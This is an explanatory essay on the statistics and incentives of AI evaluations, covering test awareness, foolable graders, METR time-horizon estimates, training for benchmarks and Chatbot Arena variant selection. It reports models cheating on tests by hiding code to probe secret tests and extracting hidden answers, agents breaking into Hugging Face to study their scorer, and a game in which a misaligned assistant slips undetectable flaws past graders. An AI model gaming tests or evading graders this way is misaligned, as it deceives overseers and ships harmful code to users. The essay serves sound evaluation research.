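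Even a real conversation becomes partly artificial when a new model takes it over. One method removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. To check whether this removes traces of the original model, Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages. The original model's identity still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in scores, with no steady decline as they replaced more. OpenAI reports a related problem with tools. If the simulated tool replies are inconsistent, a model may detect that the scenario is artificial even though the conversation came from a real user.

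The developer can also make real use look more like the tests. Kovařík and colleagues mention restricting a deployed model's inputs to match the tests. For example, a company could let its coding assistant work only in a standard environment that it also uses for testing, and remove details that would identify a live customer system. This reduces u directly, but it makes the product less useful, since the assistant may need some of those details to do its job. Kovařík and colleagues don't measure how well this approach works.

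Some researchers alter the model's internal activity, rather than its inputs, so that it treats a test as real use. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and co-authors trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used this method to make it behave during tests as it did with real users. When a model has been trained this way, the evaluator knows in advance what the correct result is.

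Results from an ordinary model are harder to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview and reports that suppressing internal signs of test awareness made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even then, the model misbehaved less than unmodified Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The unaltered tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer against misuse than it was, but the intervention may also have weakened its caution along with its awareness. The evaluator would need real usage data to distinguish these explanations.

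## A grader that can be fooled

Even if the model cannot recognise a test, the result still depends on the grader. If the grader misses some harmful outputs, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks.

Let p be the true rate of harmful output. The grader's sensitivity s is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The evaluator then sees

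observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the grader flags nothing in 299 attempts. The zero-failure bound then limits the observed rate to 1%. False alarms can only raise the observed rate, so p × s is also at most 1%, and p is at most 1% divided by s. If the grader catches half of all harmful outputs, the upper bound on p is 2%, and the evaluator needs 598 attempts without a flag to bring it back to 1%.

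The evaluator also has to estimate s, for example by giving the grader outputs known to be harmful. If the grader flags 20 out of 20, the 95% lower bound on s is 86%, and the upper bound on p rises only to about 1.2%. If it flags 10 out of 20, the lower bound on s is 30% and the upper bound on p is 3.3%. Estimating s and bounding p can each go wrong 5% of the time, so the final claim has only 90% confidence.

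False alarms matter more when the grader does flag something. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a grader flags 80% of harmful outputs (s) and 2% of harmless ones (f). If it flags 3% of all outputs, only about 1.3% are actually harmful, and two thirds of the flags are wrong. When harms are this rare, somebody has to check the flagged outputs by hand.

These calculations treat s as a fixed property of the grader. But a grader might catch nearly every crude security flaw and almost no subtle ones, in which case s depends on which kind the model produces.

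### Harm that passes as good behaviour

Kovařík and colleagues add a grader that can be fooled to their game about a coding assistant that cannot tell tests from real use. Besides writing secure or openly insecure code, the assistant can now *pretend*, which means taking whichever action serves it best among those the evaluator has no chance of detecting. For example, it might add a flaw so subtle that the grader passes the program as secure.

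For a misaligned assistant, pretending to behave well is just as safe as behaving well and is worth more. Open misbehaviour is worth even more than pretending. The assistant therefore always either pretends or misbehaves openly.

Suppose an openly insecure program is worth 1 to the assistant and a subtly flawed one is worth w = 0.02. With N tests, its best rate of open misbehaviour is

1 − N/(N + 1) × 1/(1 − w)

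or zero if that is negative.

| Tests | Rate of open misbehaviour | Chance that the evaluator catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2% | 53% |
| 30 | 1.3% | 31% |
| 49 or more | 0 | 0 |

With 49 or more tests, the assistant passes every time and then puts a subtle flaw in every program it writes for users. Over 10,000 uses, these flaws are worth as much to it as 200 openly insecure programs. When the evaluator noticed every misbehaviour, 1,000 tests kept the average number of insecure programs below four.

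The same formula describes an assistant that slightly prefers behaving well to staying unreleased. It also passes every test but does no harm. The two have identical test records, so more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

This result depends mainly on the assumption that pretending carries no risk. If the grader caught one subtle flaw in 200, an assistant that always pretended would pass 1,000 tests less than 1% of the time. It could improve its chances by pretending less often, but it would then produce, on average, at most about 740 subtly flawed programs in 10,000 uses. Long tests can therefore make up for a weak grader, but not for one that never notices a certain kind of harm.

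Kovařík and colleagues also point out that an aligned assistant can make mistakes. If it writes insecure code by accident in 0.1% of tasks, it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. In the game without pretending, a misaligned assistant has the same chance if it gains nothing from behaving well and picks its best rate of misbehaviour. The likelihood ratio is then 1, even though the grader makes no errors.

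A model can fool a grader without any strategy. Kovařík and colleagues cite an experiment in which Christiano and co-authors trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using people's judgements of its attempts as the reward. The hand learned to look as if it were grasping the object, because the people rewarded that too.

### How METR fits a time horizon

The grader in a capability test can also credit a model with successes it did not earn. A recent example comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models.

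METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and does not depend on how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates or times from quality checks.
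2. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process.
3. Language models, keyword searches and people look for runs in which the model may have cheated. Several reviewers then check those runs and decide whether to change their scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%.

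The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. If t is the time a task takes people and h is the model's horizon, one can write it as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, a model has an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. This is the item response formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

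### Three values for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

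The horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these runs:

| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR considers none of these values robust. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years.

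METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this upper bound on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

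OpenAI agents seemed to show a similar interest in hidden tests when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. METR investigated the break-in and found in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### What each rule assumes

Suppose 100 runs produce 40 honest successes, 25 cheats and 35 failures. The success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures and 65% if they count as successes. If the evaluator discards the cheats, the rate is 40 out of 75, or 53%.

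The rules differ on how many of the 25 cheating runs would have succeeded if the model had not cheated. Call that share c. The honest success rate is then

(40 + 25c) / 100

Counting cheats as failures assumes that c is 0, and counting them as successes assumes that it is 1. Discarding them also assumes a value for c, namely 53%, the success rate in the other 75 runs.

None of these values is very plausible. A model might cheat on a task it could do honestly because cheating takes less work, so c could be well above 0. But a model that is stuck has more reason to cheat, so c is probably below the success rate in the other runs.

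If cheating is more common on hard tasks, discarding the cheating runs leaves easy tasks overrepresented. Suppose 60 of the runs are on short tasks, with 35 honest successes, 5 cheats and 20 failures, and the other 40 are on long tasks, with 5 honest successes, 20 cheats and 15 failures. Without the cheats, the success rate is 64% on short tasks, 25% on long ones and 53% overall. If the cheating runs had succeeded honestly at the rate for their task length, the overall rate would be 48%. In an extreme case, discarding cheats left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

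Without evidence about c, the evaluator can only justify reporting a range of 40% to 65%. The evaluator could narrow the range by closing the loophole and running the same tasks again. Changing the instructions might also help, since METR believes that cheating rates can depend on the exact wording of a task and its prompts. A developer that wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous should use the upper end of the range until it has evidence about c.

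The lower end is correct only if the reviewers found every cheat. If they catch 80% of cheats and found 25, they missed about six, which are among the 40 apparently honest successes, and the lower end falls to 34%.

A range of 25 percentage points in success rates can become a much wider range in hours. Suppose all 100 runs are on 16-hour tasks and the evaluator already knows β. The fitted curve then gives

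horizon = 16 hours × (success rate / failure rate)^(1/β)

| Cheating runs count as | Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40% | 11 hours | 7 hours |
| Nothing | 53% | 18 hours | 21 hours |
| Successes | 65% | 30 hours | 55 hours |

The same 25 disputed runs change the horizon almost threefold with the steeper curve and almost eightfold with the flatter one. These numbers are invented, but they show how METR's estimates could differ so much.

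METR is reassured that it and OpenAI could so plainly see GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and other misbehaviour, and takes this as a sign that they would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That inference holds only if they can detect careful misbehaviour about as well as careless misbehaviour, which the *pretend* action rules out. METR seems aware of the problem, since it writes that it might become *more* worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

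### How few long tasks there are

METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, and two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol exceed that limit.

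The version of the suite that METR released in January contains 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR has timed people on only five of those 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

Six runs on each long task make 186 runs, but runs on the same task are not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the long tasks behave similarly, and the mixed ones succeed about half the time, the correlation between runs on the same task is about 0.67. By the design-effect formula, the 186 runs provide about as much information as 43 independent runs. With so little data, a few tasks with a loophole can change the estimate.

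Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. The previous version of the suite had 14 long tasks, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate. With 31, it was 2.3 times. The estimates also changed, although the models had not. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise.

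Errors in the human times matter too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them might lower the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The errors probably inflate the horizons by weakening the measured relation between task length and success. This flattens the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

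### Errors that nobody exploits

A grader can be wrong even when nobody is trying to fool it. For the January version of its suite, METR changed 53 tasks and removed 15, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had an error, or the task was too easy to cheat on.

OpenAI found many such errors in February 2026 when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests on models' attempts to fix problems in real software. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those 138 problems had flawed tests.

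"Flawed" here means that the tests reject correct solutions, not that the problem has no solution or that a wrong answer would pass. For example, a test may check for a detail that the task never mentioned, in which case a model will still succeed if its solution happens to include that detail. In the formula, with success in place of harm, this flaw corresponds to a low s.

The 59.4% is about 82 of the 138 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 because models did badly on them, so flawed tests are probably much rarer among the other problems. Still, if the tests for those 82 rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%. A developer who took a score of 80% as evidence that a model fails a fifth of such problems would then be badly wrong.

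Automatic tests can also be too generous. METR reports that agents did substantially worse in follow-up work that judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. Code can pass all its tests and still be something nobody would want to use. A test suite can therefore have a low s and a high f at once, and its score alone does not show which error is larger.

### Newer tasks with human graders

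*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents newer METR measurements, published in November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

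One of the new tasks asks models to design AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then score. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Another task asks models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Extracting hidden source code would not help a model much with the first task, because there is no hidden test suite and the score depends on a researcher's opinion.

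Human graders are slow and may disagree with one another, and a system can learn in training to satisfy them without doing the job, as the robotic hand did. The sensitivity of METR's reviewers would also have to be measured, for instance by mixing in work with known faults, before their marks could support an upper bound.

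## A developer that trains for the test

The last of the six assumptions behind a clean run was that the developer does not game the test. A developer that knows what kinds of task the evaluator uses can violate this assumption by training its model for those and neglecting everything else. It can do this without cheating or seeing any test questions.

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models training for the test as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The paper proves that an evaluator can encourage broader training by keeping its tasks secret, but this advantage can shrink as the developer learns what the tests contain.

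### The game, with three tasks

The game starts from a finite universe F of tasks. Each task f gives a model θ a score f(θ) and has a weight μ(f), which represents how much the task matters in real use. The weights add up to 1, and the evaluator wants to maximise

value to society = sum over all tasks of μ(f) × f(θ)

The evaluator knows only some of the tasks. The developer may know others, because companies often have internal tests that outsiders never see. The evaluator first publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks. The developer, which cares only about the published score, then trains its model. Finally, the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

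Suppose a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests in English, Spanish and Swahili, and a third of users write in each language. Its training budget is fixed, and the model's score in a language is the square root of that language's share of the budget, so a quarter of the budget gives a score of 50%. An even split gives 58% in every language. But if the evaluator announces that it tests only in English and Spanish, the company gets its best score by splitting the whole budget between those two. Its published score rises to 71%, while the average across users falls to 47%.

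Theorem 2.3 generalises the example. If the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best model for society. Tasks outside the set don't affect the score, so the developer has no reason to improve the model on them.

The proof only has to construct one harmful case, so the theorem does not show that every public benchmark is harmful. Refusal training in English probably carries over partly to Swahili. If it carried over completely, Swahili speakers would lose nothing when the company ignored their language.

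### Keeping the tasks secret

Now suppose the evaluator keeps its set of tasks secret and draws one at random for the test. The developer does best by weighting each task by the probability that it expects the evaluator to draw it. In the example, the result depends on those expectations:

| Expected chance of English, Spanish, Swahili | Share of training for Swahili | Average across users | Loss to society |
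|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0% | 47% | 10.6 points |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 11% | 56% | 2.2 points |
| A third each | 33% | 58% | 0 |

Let π be the developer's expectations, and B the largest difference between two models' scores on any one task. Theorem 2.7 states that

loss to society ≤ 4B × total variation distance between μ and π

A short argument gives an even better bound:

1. For each task, take the score of the best model for society and subtract the score of the developer's model. The result lies between −B and B.
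2. Weighted by the developer's expectations, these differences average zero or less, because the developer chose the model with the highest expected score.
3. Weighted by μ, their average is the loss to society.
4. Replacing one set of weights with the other changes the average by at most 2B times the distance between them.

The loss is therefore at most 2B times the distance, which is half the published bound. Since the loss can never exceed B, the published bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter, and the sharper bound only when it is below a half. Both bounds are loose in the example. In the middle row, where the distance is 0.13, the published bound is 53 points and the actual loss is 2.2.

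A developer that can't predict the test gains little by specialising. Keeping the test secret works only if the developer's expectations about it are broad and roughly match what matters to society. If the developer expects the usual coding and mathematics, secrecy will change little. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such expectations are not always measurable or consistent.

The evaluator in the example still has no test in Swahili, and the company trains for Swahili only because it wrongly believes there might be one. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism benefits from a developer that overestimates the evaluator. If the company knew that the evaluator could draw only English or Spanish, it would return to the first row of the table, even if the draw were random. The benefit therefore comes from hiding the pool of tasks, and a fixed set would give the same incentive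 the first time if the evaluator kept it secret. Neither method helps with tasks that the developer doesn't know about.

### What repeated tests give away

A score from one task is too noisy for a leaderboard. If the evaluator draws k tasks from a large pool and averages the scores, the variance falls by a factor of about k. With a standard deviation of 30 points between tasks, the average of ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points.

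But a larger draw also reveals more. After each round, the developer learns which k tasks the evaluator used and updates its expectations. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with exactly the right weights, μ, and treats them as if they were worth |F| observations, where |F| is the number of tasks in the universe. After t rounds it has seen kt tasks, and what it has seen makes up a share kt/(kt + |F|) of its new expectations. The distance from μ cannot exceed that share, which gives Theorem 3.5:

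loss after t rounds ≤ 4B × kt/(kt + |F|)

This bound is below B only while kt is less than a third of |F|. With 1,000 tasks and 10 drawn per round, the bound is informative for 33 rounds. The sharper constant of 2B extends that to 99 rounds. Only the bound approaches 4B over time, though the paper describes the loss itself as doing so.

How quickly the developer learns depends heavily on the weight it gives to its starting beliefs. The theorem as worded gives them the weight of a single observation, but the proof uses a weight of |F|. If the developer gave them the weight of 50 observations, even the sharper bound would become uninformative after five rounds of ten tasks.

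A developer could also learn from repeated tasks. If the evaluator's pool contained only 100 of the 1,000 tasks, ten rounds of ten tasks would produce about 45 matching pairs from different rounds, compared with four or five if the pool contained all 1,000. The developer could infer that the pool was small long before round 33.

Leakage does much less damage if the pool covers most of what matters. Even if a developer knows the exact distribution from which the evaluator draws tasks, the loss is at most 2B times the distance between that distribution and μ. If the pool covers 90% of what matters, in the right proportions, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.2B.

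### Adding newly discovered tasks

The proposed remedy is for the evaluator to keep changing what its tests cover. In each round, it discovers a neglected task, perhaps through user complaints, and the most neglected tasks are the most likely to be discovered. It then moves a fraction ρ of the test's weight to that task and similar ones. New questions of the old kind would not be enough, because the developer is learning which skills the evaluator tests.

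Theorem 4.2 limits the expected loss to the smaller of two quantities:

kt/(kt + |F|) and (1 − ρ)ᵗ × √(D₀/2) + ε

The left one describes how much the developer has learned, though the theorem omits the factor of 4B. On the right, D₀ measures how far the original test was from what matters, and the term containing it shrinks as the evaluator corrects the test. That term halves about every seven rounds at ρ = 0.1. The remaining error, ε, comes from each correction being approximate.

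Truong and colleagues claim in their abstract that continual updating can recover alignment asymptotically. In their proof, ε disappears only if all tasks matter equally and each correction spreads its weight evenly over all of them. An evaluator that could make such corrections would already have a test for every task. In the case they plot, ε is about 0.4 and the average scores in their one-round simulations stay below roughly 0.55, so the bound allows most of the value to be lost.

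The evaluator also has to find and prepare new tasks quickly. Truong and colleagues point out that HELM, Stanford's public benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year.

### The MMLU-Pro experiment

Truong and colleagues tried out the theory on tasks with a realistic structure, using the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro. They fitted a statistical model that explained the right and wrong answers in terms of eight underlying skills, and estimated how much each question relied on each skill. They then simulated an evaluator who knew only four of the skills and a developer with a fixed capacity to divide among all eight. The simulations used a pool of 400 questions, 90 of which relied only on the four skills the evaluator knew.

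When the evaluator published its questions, the value to society stayed well below the best possible, no matter how many it published. When it drew them in secret, a developer that knew all eight skills came close to the best possible value once it had enough sample tasks to train on. Secrecy helped less when the developer knew fewer of the skills hidden from the evaluator.

Truong and colleagues then simulated 200 rounds, drawing between 1 and 64 questions in each. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster with larger draws. With ρ at 0.1 or 0.2, the loss rose at first and then fell. The results were worst when each round revealed many tasks and the coverage rarely changed. They say many benchmarks work this way by default.

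They also derived a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which gives noise and loss equal weight:

k = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores between tasks. For the 400 questions, the formula gave about 10 tasks at ρ = 0.01 and 12 at ρ = 0.1, while the best values in the simulation were 3 and 34. Truong and colleagues still consider the formula adequate, partly because many other numbers of tasks did nearly as well as the best one at ρ = 0.1. But they set σ to 1.41, and scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the formula recommends 3 or 4 tasks at ρ = 0.1.

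Only the structure of the questions comes from real data. The simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so the experiment can't show whether real developers do. The fixed capacity is an especially strong assumption because it means improving one skill always makes another worse, whereas real models often improve at many things at once. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, cite evidence that a general ability explains much of the variation in benchmark scores, but also examples of training that raised scores without a comparable gain in general ability. How much a published test distorts development depends on which kind of training companies use to raise their scores.

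### Developers who compete for rank

Chen, Zhang and Hardt study a contest in which developers can all train for the same benchmark and are rewarded according to their rank. They prove that under current benchmarks, such a contest generally has no equilibrium in which each developer settles on a fixed level of effort.

Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and the developer of the weaker of two models can take the lead by spending 4 on training. If it does, the stronger model's developer trains just enough to regain the lead. The weaker model's developer has then spent 4 for nothing, so it would rather not train. But if it doesn't train, the stronger model's developer has no need to train either, which makes overtaking worthwhile again.

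Their remedy is tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every model on the same task data before scoring it. This leaves developers little to gain from training for the benchmark themselves. The auditors in the sandbagging experiment used similar training to remove underperformance. In a case study where each model was first trained for 3,000 steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. But the models came from one family and each was at least twice the size of the next, so a developer could probably overtake a rival of similar quality with much less training.

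Tune-before-test makes the ranking on the tested tasks fairer but gives developers no reason to improve on other tasks. Private tasks can encourage broader improvement, though not always in the right skills. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 customer groups and 13 benchmarks. Private tasks brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few, depending on which skills the private versions rewarded. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, since the gap between scores and satisfaction partly reflects the simulation's design.

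### Who holds the private tests

The evaluator in the game acts in society's interest and controls its own secrets. In practice, a developer may own test problems, as with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50, which it would receive without solutions.

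OpenAI later had all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with solutions. Only a "verbal agreement" prevented OpenAI from training on this material, according to an Epoch statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark has contained 338 problems since a correction in June 2026, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest. In the terms of the game, the test is largely published for OpenAI but secret for its competitors.

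Other private tests belong to companies and governments. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, runs the SEAL leaderboards on undisclosed questions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has built private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, according to its parent agency, NIST. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues warn that a company that runs a private benchmark and sells services to developers may shape the test to favour its clients. They recommend keeping the questions private but publishing what the test measures and the evidence for that claim, as the College Board does for the SAT, the US university admissions test.

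Even an independent evaluator can find it hard to keep its questions secret. To test a model that runs on the developer's computers, it has to send its questions there, and the developer can record them. The number of tasks revealed is then the number the evaluator runs, even if it publishes none of them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes sending both the model and the questions, encrypted, to protected hardware where neither side can read the other's material. This would slow the leakage in Theorem 3.5, but developers would have to send their most valuable files outside their own systems.

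*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) instead proposes a sealed exam that the organisers release afterwards so that outsiders can check it. Because each release would reveal all the tasks at once, the next exam would have to cover different skills as well as include new questions to keep developers from specialising.

### Gaps between public and private scores

If developers train for public tests, their models should do worse on comparable private ones. CAISI published scores in May 2026 that seem to show this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. It came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software problems, but was 34 points behind on PortBench, a private test of translating programs into other programming languages.

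| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same two scores as DeepSeek's model. Both benchmarks rank the four models in the same order, with wider gaps on PortBench. Those wider gaps could appear even if no developer trained for the public benchmark, because flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified may cap its scores at about 84%. The figures are therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek trained for the public benchmark more than others did.

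FrontierMath allows a closer comparison because OpenAI has the solutions to some of its problems, while Epoch AI withholds the solutions to others. In the three easier tiers, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those whose solutions are withheld. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 53 withheld solutions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 25 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either no inflation or a great deal of it.

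In the hardest tier, the score was instead higher on the problems that OpenAI couldn't see, at 55% compared with 25% on those it could. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems and 5 of the 28 others. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* calls this "no evidence of over-fitting", which is fair. But such a large difference suggests that the withheld problems may be easier, which could hide a moderate advantage from seeing the others. Epoch also made these comparisons before its June correction, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

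In the easier tiers, OpenAI has the text of the withheld problems too, so it could train for that kind of mathematics and do equally well on both sets. The comparison can show whether a model has memorised solutions, but not whether its developer trained for the tested tasks at the expense of others. To tell whether a gap comes from memorisation or from a difference in difficulty, Epoch could check whether models from other developers, who have seen neither set, show the same gap. Its agreement with OpenAI allows Epoch to run that test and publish the results.

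## A developer that can try many times

A developer can raise its score without training for the test by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. That result will overstate what the model can do, because it is partly due to chance.

### How much the best of N inflates a score

Suppose a developer has N versions of a model, all equally good, and each has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. On a test of 500 questions, a version's score has a standard deviation of √(0.25/500), or 2.24 percentage points. The best of N scores is on average

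50% + 2.24 points × e(N)

where e(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions tested | e(N) | Average best score | Chance that the best score is 54% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.4% | 34% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 54.6% | 71% |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions, and going from 10 to 30 adds just over a point. The table assumes that the versions' errors are independent, but versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls to 2.4 points for 10 versions and 3.2 for 30, and if their answers are identical, there is no inflation.

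In a safety test, the developer would pick the version that looks least dangerous. A model that produces harmful output 1% of the time has a 5% chance of producing none in 299 attempts. With ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes this test is 40%, and with thirty it is 78%. An evaluator could apply the Bonferroni correction and require 637 clean attempts from each of the thirty versions, but would have no reason to do so if the developer showed them only the one that passed.

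Testing the chosen version again on new questions removes the bias. The developer made its choice using the old questions, so luck on those questions has no effect on the new score.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one AI model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. The scores resemble chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

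Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the scores they chose. Between January and March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. They identified the owners by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so the counts are approximate. The paper's later conference abstract no longer names Meta and reports that one provider tested 27 variants before a public model took second place.

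Meta's Llama 4 entry was also a different model from the one the public could download, so even a perfectly accurate score for it would not have described the public model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference".

Singh and colleagues prove that the best of several noisy scores is too high on average, but not by how much. Their simulation was meant to estimate the size of this error, but the paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

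They also ran an experiment on the live site. Two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain from testing 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also said that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. In a more technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

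The operators are probably closer to the truth about the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents and no ties, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points by chance. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 30 would gain about 22. Gains of 50 or 100 points require variants that really differ in how much voters like them, and a retest would not remove the part of the gain that comes from those differences.

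But the overlapping intervals do not refute the complaint, because a company that may keep the higher score benefits from noise. Each copy's score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and the observed 17-point difference is ordinary noise.

Testing private variants also gives a developer more data. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when they ran three variants instead of one. They then trained a model on data that was 70% Arena examples. Its win rate against a fixed rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, was 49.9%, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without Arena data. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was slightly lower. The operators reply that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result may not carry over to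 the live leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants, suggesting a limit of three at a time. The operators have done neither. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) was publicly logging changes to its method. The site is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing (Arena, 2026). Arena now labels the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after release. The operators had at first planned to apply this label only to models from companies that tested more than ten variants in parallel.

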